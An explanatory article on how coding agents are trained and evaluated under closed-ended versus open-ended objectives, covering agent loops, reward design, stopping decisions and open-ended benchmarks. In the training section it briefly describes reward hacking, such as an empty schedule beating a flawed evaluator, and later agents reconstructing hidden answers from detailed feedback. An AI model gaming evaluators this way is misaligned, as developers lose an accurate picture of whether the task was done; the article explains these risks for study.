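# Open-ended and closed-ended objectives in training and evaluating coding agents

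## Closed-ended and open-ended objectives

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it ends the run itself or reaches a limit. People give these agents two kinds of objective. A closed-ended objective, such as repairing a bug so that the tests pass, has a definite end point. An open-ended objective is scored by a number, such as the running time of a program or the cost of a delivery plan, and nobody knows whether that number can still be improved. The difference matters when the agent has to decide whether to keep working, and when a developer trains the model by rewarding some runs over others.

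### How a run proceeds

A language model by itself only generates text from text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness runs it in a loop. The harness describes tools to the model (read a file, edit a file, run a command), carries out the tool calls the model writes, and manages the text the model receives. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a run as one execution of this loop, from the initial prompt to the agent's final answer. The model retains no information between steps of the loop, so the harness sends it the task again each time, with a record of what has happened so far.

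*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a minimal agent whose loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the harness gets the model's next action. If the action is "finish", the run ends and the agent returns its patch, which contains its proposed changes to the code. Otherwise, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and starts the next pass, up to a maximum number of passes.

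Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, walks through a typical case in its documentation for developers. The request is to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. In turn 1 the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In turn 2 it reads the file and its tests. In turn 3 it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In turn 4 it writes a sentence reporting the fix and calls no tool, which ends the loop. A turn, also called a step, is one such cycle of model output, tool call and result. (Usage varies: Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for the whole exchange from the user's request to the final message.)

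The loop ended at turn 4 because the model wrote a message without a tool call. Stopping is therefore model behaviour, and training can change it. A harness can also end a run early. With a cap of two turns, the run above would have ended before the edit.

The opposite intervention is an outer loop, a program or instruction that restarts or prolongs an agent's work after the agent would have stopped. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a loop in which the user states a condition and a second model checks it each time the agent tries to stop. If the result doesn't meet the condition, the second model sends the agent back to work, unless the allotted turns have run out. The stated advantage is that the agent no longer has to judge what is "good enough".

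### Tests, visible and hidden

A unit test is a short program that runs one part of the code on a chosen input and checks the result against the expected one. A test for a shop's discount rule might input an order of 100 euros and check that the code returns a price of 90 euros. Programmers write tests to catch mistakes. In benchmarks and training environments, the same tests serve as an evaluator, the program that checks a submission and returns a pass, a fail or a score.

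The agent can usually run some of the tests while it works, but the result depends on hidden tests that it can't see during the run. Hidden tests are needed because code can pass the visible ones without doing the job. One of Valente's tasks required a shop program to reject orders without a customer or products. The agent's patch passed every visible test but failed the hidden evaluation, because the program crashed with the wrong type of error when a customer record lacked an identifier. Since no visible test exposed this failure, the agent would have had to think of the case itself.

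### How test results change a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training reward comes from a program, such as a test suite, instead of a model trained on human preferences. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for software agents. Each task consists of a code repository, a problem description and a set of tests. The model attempts the task several times, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. The evaluator then runs the tests on each final patch and assigns a binary reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

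GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common way of turning those rewards into a change in the model. It compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two passing runs lie above it and the six failing runs below. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to write each next piece of text, so that the text of the two passing runs becomes more likely and the text of the other six less likely. Then it moves on to other tasks. (The standard formula also scales each difference by the spread of rewards in the group.)

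If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A binary reward also treats all passing runs alike. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that an elegant repair and a clumsy one receive the same positive credit. The version of GRPO that *CUA-SWE* (2026) applies to whole development runs also gives the same credit to all the text the model generated within a run, including the decisive edit, a needless second reading of a file, and the message that ended the run.

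A developer can replace the binary reward with a graded reward that rises with the measured quality of the solution. Passing attempts that differ in quality then receive different rewards, so GRPO has a training signal even when every attempt passes.

All of this happens between runs. During a run the weights stay fixed, so an agent that improves its program over twenty turns does so only because it has a longer record to work from. "Learning from feedback" can mean either process.

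### The two kinds of objective

A closed-ended objective has a fixed check, and once a result passes it, further work cannot improve the score. The standard example is bug repair checked with hidden tests. An open-ended objective scores solutions by degree, and in practice no one can prove that a given solution is the best possible.

*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) defines open-ended coding tasks in nearly the same way, as tasks where proving a solution optimal is impractical at the scale that matters and evaluators score quality continuously. An earlier definition in *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the task description can generate endless new instances of varying difficulty. This third condition protects a benchmark against leaked answers but does not change the goal an agent pursues within a run, so the two-part definition is enough for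 questions about stopping.

A small scheduling problem shows the difference. Five jobs take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours and must run on two identical machines, with no job split between them. The evaluator is easy to write. It checks that every job appears exactly once, adds up the hours on each machine, and returns the larger total, which is the time when the last job finishes.

A common rule of thumb is to assign the longest jobs first, giving each one to the machine with less work so far. This is called a greedy schedule because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. Each machine gets a 3-hour job and then a 2-hour job, for a total of 5 hours, and the last 2-hour job brings one of them to 7. Putting both 3-hour jobs on one machine and the three 2-hour jobs on the other would finish everything in 6 hours.

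Now suppose the objective is "finish within 8 hours". The greedy schedule passes, and an agent that spends fifty more turns finding the 6-hour schedule gets the same result. Finishing time is a matter of degree, but the pass mark makes the objective closed-ended. How much work the agent must do depends on where that mark is set. At 6 hours, the greedy schedule fails and the agent has to search for a better one, while at 5 hours every agent fails, however long it runs. *Loop engineering* gives the practical example of an instruction to raise a web page's score to 90 or above on Lighthouse, an auditing tool that grades pages out of 100, and to stop after five tries.

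"Finish as early as possible" is different, because the greedy schedule can be improved by an hour. But with five jobs, even this objective has an end. The jobs add up to 12 hours of work, which two machines need at least 6 hours to complete, so a 6-hour schedule is the best possible. Strictly speaking, the toy version is open-ended only for someone who doesn't know this limit.

With thousands of jobs, this argument often can't show whether a schedule is the best possible. Suppose the total work divided by the number of machines is 1,000 hours, and the best known schedule takes 1,003. The extra 3 hours may be waste, or they may be unavoidable because the jobs don't fit together any better. Proving that they are unavoidable requires showing that no other assignment is faster. Five jobs can be assigned to two machines in 32 ways, but a thousand jobs can be assigned in 2 to the power of 1,000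 ways, a number with 302 digits.

Some methods are faster than listing every possibility. With only two machines and job lengths in whole hours, a table of all the sums that one machine can reach is enough to find the optimal schedule, even for thousands of jobs. But the table needs an entry for every combination of loads, so it quickly becomes too large as machines are added. Real computing clusters also have memory limits, deadlines and jobs that must wait for other jobs. He et al. claim that on a production-scale cloud cluster, checking that a schedule is valid is easy, but certifying that it is optimal is intractable.

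Since the best solution is unknown, the score has to be relative to something else, commonly a human or baseline solution known as the reference solution. In one scheme that He and colleagues use, a submission scores 0 unless it beats the baseline. If it does, its score is the difference between the submission's value and the baseline's, divided by the larger of the two. With the 7-hour greedy schedule as the baseline, the 6-hour schedule would score one seventh.

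### Score, certificate and feedback

Much of the confusion about open-ended tasks comes from running together three properties that can vary separately.

A task can have a graded score instead of a binary one and still be closed-ended. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives partial credit for the parts of a software change that work, but an agent can still solve a task completely and then cannot score any higher. Programming contests often give partial credit too, by awarding points for groups of tests.

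Closed-ended and open-ended objectives also differ in whether anyone can certify the optimum. Suppose the task is to connect a set of towns with the least total length of cable. The score is graded, since it is a length, but a simple greedy method finds a network that is provably the shortest. If each town can have only a limited number of cables, no known efficient method always finds the best network. He and colleagues use the mathematical form of these two problems to show how a small added restriction makes a closed-ended task open-ended.

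The last is whether the agent gets feedback and may resubmit during the run. This does not depend on whether the objective is closed-ended or open-ended. He and colleagues train models on open-ended problems in a single turn, where the model writes one program, which is then scored for use in training. An agent working on the same problem could instead receive its score after every submission and try again.

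| Task | Score | Can anyone certify that no better result exists? | Evaluator's result during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a bug, hidden tests decide | pass or fail | yes, once the tests pass | none |
| Raise a Lighthouse score to 90 | pass or fail, on a graded quantity | yes, once the score is 90 | after each try |
| Shortest cable network, no limits per town | graded | yes | depends on the set-up |
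| Schedule thousands of jobs on a cluster, one submission | graded | no | none |
| The same, with repeated submissions | graded | no | after each submission |

A study that compares the top row with the bottom row changes all three properties at once. If agents work longer in the bottom row, the cause could be the lack of an optimum, or an evaluator that kept returning a number they could try to beat.

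### Other meanings of "open-ended"

Developers often call a request open-ended when it is merely underspecified. Anthropic's documentation gives "improve this codebase" as an example of an open-ended prompt and warns that a run on it can take a long time. Such a request has no evaluator, so there is no score to maximise and no fact about whether the agent stopped too soon. *DUET* (2026) uses the word in a related sense, for tasks where several outputs may be valid and a second agent grades them without a reference answer.

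In research on artificial evolution, "open-ended" describes systems that keep producing new things indefinitely. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley published in 2011, drops the objective and rewards behaviour for differing from what came before. POET, from 2019, keeps generating new environments along with agents that can cope with them. He et al. borrow from this tradition when they measure how varied the solutions to a problem are. But their problems keep a fixed objective throughout, and are open-ended only in that there is no point at which someone can declare it achieved.

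### When agents stop, and what training has to do with it

On a closed-ended task, an agent can keep working for too long. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) defines termination lag as the number of steps between the agent's first correct patch and the end of its run. Some of those steps are reasonable, because the agent cannot see whether the hidden tests pass and can only get evidence by checking its work.

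On an open-ended task, the worry is instead that the agent will stop too early. Satisficing means stopping at a result judged good enough even though a better one may be reachable. This can be sensible, since every turn takes time and money. A stop is premature only if the agent itself ends the run while budget remains and a better score is reachable. Calling a stop premature requires evidence, such as a longer run or a reference solution that did better, because the score alone doesn't show how much room was left.

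The first two questions about coding agents under the two kinds of objective are therefore when they stop and how training affects this. A model trained on binary rewards gains nothing by improving a solution that already passes, and it may carry the habit of stopping there into tasks where improvement counts. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does. Graded rewards reinforce improvement, but they also reinforce anything else that raises the measured score, including reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task. For example, if the scheduling evaluator didn't check that every job appears, an empty schedule would finish in 0 hours and beat every valid schedule.

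## The arithmetic of stopping and reward

An agent that has written a patch can submit it or spend another round checking and revising it. When hidden pass/fail tests decide the result, the choice depends on four numbers. Let p be the chance that the current patch is right, f the chance that another round repairs a wrong patch, b the chance that it breaks a right one, and c the cost of the round as a fraction of the value of a pass. If a pass is worth 20 dollars and a round costs 1 dollar, c is 0.05.

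### Stopping when the result is hidden

An agent that stops now passes with probability p. If it works one more round and then stops, it passes either because the patch was right and survived, or because it was wrong and the round repaired it. Those two chances add up to p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f. Subtracting p leaves the gain, so another round pays when

(1 − p)f − pb > c

Suppose an agent repairs a wrong patch with probability f = 0.3 and breaks a right one with probability b = 0.03. If the current patch is right with probability p = 0.6, another round raises that probability by 0.12 − 0.018 = 0.102, ignoring the resources the round uses. At p = 0.95 the change is 0.015 − 0.0285 = −0.0135. The agent should then stop even if the round uses no resources, because it is more likely to break a right patch than to repair a wrong one.

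With no penalty per round, the break-even point is p = f/(f + b), here about 0.91. With a penalty of c = 0.05, it drops to (f − c)/(f + b), or 0.76. An agent that starts at 0.6 reaches 0.702 after one round and 0.770 after two. A third round would add only 0.046, less than the penalty. If the agent continues anyway, its chance of passing approaches 0.91 but never exceeds it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same ceiling for models that revise their answers repeatedly, assuming that f and b stay constant. That assumption is doubtful for code, since an agent probably finds the easy faults first.

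*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured f and b for open-weight models that reconsidered their answers without new evidence. The questions weren't about code, but the same calculation applies. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89%, just above its break-even point of about 87%. On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17%.

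Coding agents break correct patches often enough to matter. Cim and colleagues found that 1–8% of runs that reached a correct patch ended without one. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that changes made after an agent's own tests had passed repaired more patches than they broke for one model, but the reverse for another.

The agent also has to estimate p, and may do so poorly. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that judged their own answers became worse at recognising correct ones, and their corrections did more harm than good. An agent that underestimates p keeps revising when it should submit.

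Checking a patch before revising it can make revision worthwhile. Suppose the agent at p = 0.95 writes a test that catches half of all wrong patches and never fails a right one. If it revises only when the test fails, it can't break a right patch. It gains 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0075 before accounting for the resources used, whereas revising without a check lost 0.0135. So some work after a correct patch is sensible if checks use few enough resources. Zhang's exploratory results on selective revision are consistent with this. When Qwen2.5-7B revised every reading answer, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%, whereas a learned rule that chose which answers to revise raised it to 86.0%.

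### Stopping when the best version is kept

Now suppose the evaluator returns a score after each submission, and the agent can go back to its best version. Call the best score so far y and the score of the next attempt X. A worse attempt costs only the work spent on it, so the gain is never negative. The agent should continue while the expected improvement over the best exceeds the cost:

E[max(X − y, 0)] > c

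Suppose the best program so far runs in 5 seconds. The next attempt has a 20% chance of producing one that runs in 4 seconds, a 10% chance of producing one that runs in 3, and otherwise brings no improvement. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 seconds. If a turn is worth taking only when it is expected to save more than 0.3 seconds of running time, the agent should try. Once it has a 4-second program, the expected improvement at the same odds is only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 seconds, so it should stop. This stop is premature in the sense defined earlier, because the 3-second program is still reachable, but it is the right decision given the 0.3-second threshold.

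If turns are free up to a limit, the agent should use all of them as long as improvement is still possible. But under hidden pass/fail tests, an agent with f = 0.3 and b = 0.03 should stop making blind revisions once p reaches 0.91, even when turns are free.

What removes the risk of breaking things is the feedback, though, and not the graded score. If an evaluator revealed the hidden pass/fail result after every submission, the agent could keep its first passing patch, and b would drop out. If an evaluator withheld a graded score until the end, the agent might replace a good version with a worse one without knowing it. (Agents can often time their own programs, which gives them part of that score anyway.)

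### Optimal search and satisficing

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a more general version of the graded problem, in which the searcher also chooses where to look. Each of several closed boxes holds an unknown reward and costs something to open. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and finally takes the best reward found. Weitzman assigns each box a reservation price z, the reward in hand at which opening that box would exactly break even. Without discounting for delay, z solves

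c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. When all boxes are alike, they share one reservation price, which is the cutoff for stopping. In the running-time example the cutoff is 4.67 seconds, so an agent should stop once its program runs faster than that.

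A risky option can be worth trying first even when a safe one costs less and has a higher average payoff. In Weitzman's example, a safe research project costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55 with equal odds. A risky one costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing. Leaving out the delays in the original, the reservation prices are 70 for the safe project and 140 for the risky one, so the risky one should come first. If it fails, the safe project is still available. By the same reasoning, a coding agent may do well to try a bold rewrite before it tunes constants.

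A closed-ended objective with a visible result corresponds to boxes that each hold either a fixed reward R or nothing. A box's reservation price is R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening it and p is the chance of success. This is always below R, so the search ends at the first success.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the boxes are independent. A coding agent constantly violates this assumption because each version builds on the last. Suppose a change of data structure saves nothing in the first turn but has an 80% chance of saving a full second in the next. With a penalty of 0.3 seconds per turn, the two turns are worth taking together, because the expected saving of 0.8 seconds exceeds the total penalty of 0.6. An agent that looked only one turn ahead would expect no improvement and stop. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) handles boxes that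 depend on earlier ones by computing the reservation value over a sequence of boxes.

The searcher must also know how rewards are distributed. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer sampled from a language model as a box with a known cost and an unknown distribution of rewards. It concludes that no single stopping rule can keep its shortfall within a fixed bound for every distribution.

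The economist Herbert Simon had started from this lack of knowledge. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed that people simplify a choice by treating outcomes as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house decides that 15,000 dollars is acceptable and takes the first offer above that. Simon anticipates the objection that 25,000 dollars is obviously better than 16,000. One of his replies is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. (A refused offer is gone, whereas a coding agent can keep its old versions.)

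Simon's appendix derives the best acceptance price for each day. It equals the expected sale price if the house goes unsold that day and the seller sets all later prices optimally. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about future offers. A seller without that information can start high, watch what offers come in and adjust. Simon calls this moving threshold an aspiration level, and suggests that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

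Satisficing, as this came to be known, therefore uses a cutoff much like Weitzman's, but sets it by experience instead of calculating it from known odds. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey six decades of research and conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the odds are known. It can be highly effective when the odds are unknown or when nobody can compute the best option, as in some scheduling problems. So whether an agent is mistaken to stop at "good enough" on an open-ended task depends on where its threshold comes from. "Finish as early as possible" supplies no threshold, unlike "finish within 8 hours", so the agent may fall back on whatever its training has reinforced.

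### What each reward reinforces

Suppose a model attempts one task four times and writes four correct programs, which run in 10, 8, 5 and 4 seconds. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

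Speedup over a 10-second baseline gives rewards of 1, 1.25, 2 and 2.5, which average 1.6875. The other columns use rewards of 1 or 0.

| Running time | Advantage: correct or not | Advantage: speedup | Advantage: 5 seconds or less | Advantage: 3 seconds or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0 | −0.6875 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 s | 0 | −0.4375 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 s | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 s | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 0 |

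The correctness column is all zeros, as it is for many groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls a group silent when all its attempts pass or all fail. With success rate s and G attempts, that happens with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. For a task that the model solves 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are silent, so a correctness reward can change a model less as it gets better at passing. Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% across the 215,608 maths problems in the Big-Math dataset, whose solve rates had been measured.

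A pass mark of 5 seconds reinforces speed only up to that mark, since the 5-second and 4-second programs get equal credit. A mark of 3 seconds has no effect, because no program meets it. The 5-second mark would also stop having an effect once the model met it every time, so the developer would have to keep adjusting it, much as Simon's seller adjusts the asking price.

A graded reward also requires a choice of scale. If a program originally takes 10 seconds and the reward is its speedup over that time, cutting the runtime from 10 seconds to 8 adds 0.25 to the reward, and cutting it from 5 to 4 adds 0.5. If the reward is the number of seconds saved, the first cut adds 2 and the second adds 1. The speedup reward therefore puts more weight on late improvements to an already fast program.

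Dividing by the standard deviation would distort the comparison. Four programs with speedups of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01 would get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as two failures and two passes. The 1% difference may be only timing noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows formally that the division amplifies noise when rewards barely differ. Liu and colleagues removed the division because it also gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

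### From reward to stopping habit

These advantages apply to whole runs, including the decision to stop. Suppose the run that produced the 10-second program stopped at its first working version, and the run that produced the 4-second program went through five more revisions. The speedup reward makes stopping early less likely and the longer effort more likely, while the correctness reward leaves both unchanged. If the 5-second program had been wrong, the correctness reward would have given each of the other three runs an advantage of 0.25, reinforcing the run that stopped early as strongly as the one that kept revising.

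Bay and Yearick show that without the division, training on a binary reward raises the plain success rate. In terms of the stopping inequality, it favours another round whenever (1 − p)f − pb is above zero. The cost c has no influence unless the developer includes it in the reward. A correctness reward therefore discourages rounds that break patches but doesn't discourage harmless extra checking. Training for speed, with the best version kept and no charge for turns, should favour working up to the limit. (Rewards for individual turns, or for the best of several attempts, would change these sums.)

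That prediction applies to the tasks used in training. When the model is later used on other tasks, its stopping habit may not match their objectives. Other parts of the training method can also affect the habit. For example, the original GRPO formula divides by the length of a response, and Liu and colleagues show that this favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among incorrect ones, whatever the objective.

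Yang and colleagues tested how easily instructions could change a coding agent's stopping habit, using the open model Qwen3.6-27B on bug repairs. When they told the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed, cost fell by only 8.4%. When they asked it at its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in 6–7% of 439 cases. Fine-tuning the model on its own runs, cut off where the same patch had passed twice, reduced cost by an average of 30% over six training runs. The success rate fell by 1.2 points, and the experiment could not rule out a larger loss. In this model, changing the weights altered the habit far more than changing the prompt did. All the tasks were pass/fail, so the result doesn't show that a stopping habit carries over to graded tasks.

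## How open-ended coding benchmarks are built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. A bug-repair benchmark needs little more than bugs and hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, where nobody knows the best possible result, the designers must also choose what to compare results with, how much the agent learns about its score while it works, and how long it may work. Some of these choices turn an open-ended task into a closed-ended one.

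### Where the tasks come from

Some programming contests already rank people by score. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) collects 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, which last from about four hours to two weeks and typically attract around 1,000 people each. In one contest, a courier has to pick 50 out of 1,000 food orders and find a short route that starts and ends at the office and visits each restaurant before its customer. Finding the shortest route is impractical, so contestants write programs that search for a good one within 2 seconds, and they keep improving those programs until the contest ends.

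Contests with exact answers can supply tasks too, after some changes. For the original FrontierCS, Mang and colleagues adapted 107 contest problems by replacing objectives that had a single best answer and adding partial scores. They took another 49 problems from computer science research. One contest problem gives a list of countries and the pairs that must share a border, and asks for a square grid map in which exactly those pairs touch. The FrontierCS version rewards smaller maps. (FrontierSmith, mentioned earlier, automates this kind of conversion.)

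An expert then reviews each contest problem to check that no one knows an optimal solution and that the human reference solution is much stronger than the best model's. Because of the second check, the gap between humans and models at launch was partly due to how the designers selected problems.

Tasks can also come from published research code. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the code released with a paper and deletes the part that implements the paper's contribution. It leaves the rest of the repository intact, including the declarations of the deleted functions and the calls to them, and the agent has to write the missing implementations. All but one of the 48 tasks come from published code, and the full set covers 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics.

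One of these tasks uses SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generation. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates each part of a video to the others. SVG-EAR computes some blocks of this calculation exactly and estimates the rest. The designers deleted the code that chooses which blocks to compute exactly, as well as the code that does the computing and estimating. An advantage of making a task by deleting code is that it comes with a working solution and the workloads used to test that solution in the paper.

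For *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with experts in several fields to find tasks that allowed incremental progress and on which no current agent could reach the maximum score. Their 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific analysis, optimisation, games and mathematical proofs. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours per task. Not all of the tasks are strictly open-ended, since a proof that a computer can check has a definite end, but they all have a score that can rise over many hours.

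### Making scores comparable

In the courier problem, a route of length T earns 100,000,000 / (1,000 + T) points. Shortening it from 5,000 to 4,000 raises the score from 16,667 to 20,000, and shortening it again to 3,000 raises the score to 25,000. Benchmark designers can't average these points with points from a different contest, so they have to normalise them to a common scale.

ALE-Bench uses rank to make results from different contests comparable. It finds the place the agent's program would have taken in the original contest and converts that place into a "performance", a number on a scale similar to chess ratings that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. The human average is 1,260. However, an improved program keeps the same performance if it overtakes nobody, for example because it was already in first place.

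An agent's ranking also depends on how a benchmark combines results across problems. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, given four hours per problem, reached a contest rating of 2,104, which would put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants. Its average performance of 1,520 corresponded only to the top 22.3%. AtCoder's rating rewards a contestant's best results without penalising poor ones, so it overstates the ability of an agent with uneven results. The model reached a performance of 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, whereas humans with similar ratings did so on 56.2%. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI systems by average performance.

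FrontierCS measures distance instead of rank. A typical problem has a simple baseline and an expert's reference solution, and the score is

100 × (result − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 100 counted as 100. In one problem, a program has to identify a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers with as few queries as possible. A simple strategy needs about 10,000 queries and the expert's needs about 6,000. A program that needs 8,000 has covered half the distance and scores 50.

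A program that needs 5,000 queries scores 100, the same as the expert's. This upper limit gives the task an end point, although nobody has shown that 6,000 or even 5,000 queries is the fewest possible. Some FrontierCS problems reserve points for beating the best human solution. In one about packing squares into a larger square, matching that solution earns 95 points and beating it can earn up to 5 more. But the formula multiplies a program's progress from the baseline towards the human solution by 1.1 before applying a limit, so a program that covers 91% of that distance also gets 95.

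The baseline affects the score too. In the map problem, a program gets no points if its map is six times as many cells wide as there are countries, and full points if it is 1.5 times as many. On an example with five countries, GPT-5 produced a map 15 cells wide, while a human expert's program produced one 7 cells wide. By the formula, GPT-5's map gets 67 points, although its area is more than four times that of the expert's map.

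The same choice arises in benchmarks of program speed. GSO and SWE-fficiency both compare an agent's measured speedup with an expert's. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds, the expert's version takes 2, and the agent's takes 4. The expert's version is 5 times as fast as the original and the agent's is 2.5 times as fast, so the agent has half the expert's speedup. But the agent has saved 6 seconds to the expert's 8, or 75% as much time. If the benchmark requires the expert's speedup for a pass, the agent's patch fails.

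When FrontierCS appeared in December 2025, human experts scored 95.41 on its contest problems. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.37 on a single attempt and 52.06 on the best of five. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the simple baseline on 54% of these problems but averaged only 14.95 points. Mang and colleagues noted that Claude models did well at repairing bugs, and suggested that models tuned for closed-ended software tasks may still struggle to find high-performance solutions. That fits the worry that such training teaches models to stop once their code works, but the models differ in many other ways, so their scores can't establish the cause.

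These launch results are now old, but as of October 2026 agents were still below the top human experts on both FrontierCS and ALE-Bench, according to the FrontierCS 2 team.

### Feedback and held-out workloads

The models tested on FrontierCS each wrote one program without being able to run it, and received a score only afterwards. The results therefore measure the quality of a first attempt, but not whether a model would have improved it with feedback.

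In ALE-Bench, an agent can run its program on public inputs, generate new inputs and see the scores, but it can submit to the private evaluation only once. Imajuku and colleagues gave models four hours to revise their programs and showed them their public scores after each attempt. Average performance was more than 400 points higher than in runs where the models received feedback only when their code failed to run. For o4-mini-high, it rose from 841 to 1,520. That model also wrote more than 100 programs per problem, so the gain could come from the number of attempts as well as from the feedback.

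FrontierCS 2 separates the agent from the judge, a program that runs in its own sandbox. The agent has five hours and may submit a patch at any time. The judge returns a score on a development suite, together with the number of workloads that meet each requirement. It keeps the evaluator's code, the reference solution and a final suite private. The final suite adds workloads that the agent never sees, such as new database queries or different graphs. The agent also has no internet access, so it can't download the authors' code. (It may have seen that code in training. But a remembered copy would only match the reference, and a pass requires beating it.)

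At the end, the agent must choose one of its patches for the judge to evaluate on the final suite. The patch with the highest development score isn't always the right choice. If twenty patches are equally fast, small variations in measurement determine which one scores highest. An agent can also tune a patch too closely to the development workloads. Scoring the final patch on other workloads guards against both problems.

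Feedback costs money, which limits how often the agent can ask for it. On 25 of the 48 tasks, the agent may submit up to 100 patches for scoring, but on seven it may submit only three. On one task about serving language models, the final evaluation may take up to 30 hours, six times as long as the agent's run. When the agent has few submissions, it has to rely mostly on its own measurements.

EdgeBench also returns scores or diagnostics after a submission. At regular intervals, the harness scores a snapshot of the agent's work without showing the agent the result, so researchers can see progress and setbacks between submissions.

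In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 submissions improved that score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after the agent saw from the scores for separate parts of the analysis that its estimate of the source's motion was the main weakness. It raised that part's score from 64 to 89, and because the part counted for 30% of the total, the overall score rose by about 7 points. Under pass/fail grading, all 224 submissions would have failed. However, an agent can also use detailed feedback to reconstruct hidden answers, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the feedback on some tasks.

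### How long agents may work

EdgeBench shows most clearly how scores change with time. Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on each task, for 12 hours per run. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after 12, while GPT-5.5 rose from 36.8 to 48.4. After two hours, all five models had reached 70% to 76% of their final scores and ranked in the same order as at the end. Opus 4.8 gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours.

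The average curves closely follow the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. The formula accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average curve. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest to within about one point.

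The formula's smooth curve appeared only in averages over many tasks. On single tasks, scores stayed flat for hours, then jumped, so an agent that has made no progress for two hours can't use the formula to tell whether it should stop. Several other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for this one.

An agent's best score can rise during a run even if the agent learns nothing, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky one. To test for learning, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, both in one continuous run and in six separate two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. Because the total time was the same, the 6.9-point difference suggests that the agent benefited from its earlier files and feedback,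 though some tasks may simply need more than two uninterrupted hours.

How much an agent could remember also affected its score. On 42 tasks, the researchers compared a version of Opus 4.8 that could read up to a million tokens (pieces of text) at once with one limited to 200,000. The version with the higher limit was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve, although both could keep notes in files.

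The EdgeBench harness blocks voluntary early exits and restarts runs that end abnormally, so the curves show what agents achieve when they are kept working, not when they would stop by themselves. EdgeBench also tested two outer loops on 14 tasks. In one, the agent sets itself a goal and marks it complete only after checking the result. In the other, called the Ralph loop, a new session repeatedly takes over the same files and a written progress report. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 points with the standard harness, 43.1 with the goal loop and 43.4 with the Ralph loop. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6 respectively. Because the standard harness already prevented early stopping, this experiment compares ways to continue and can't show how much an agent loses by stopping.

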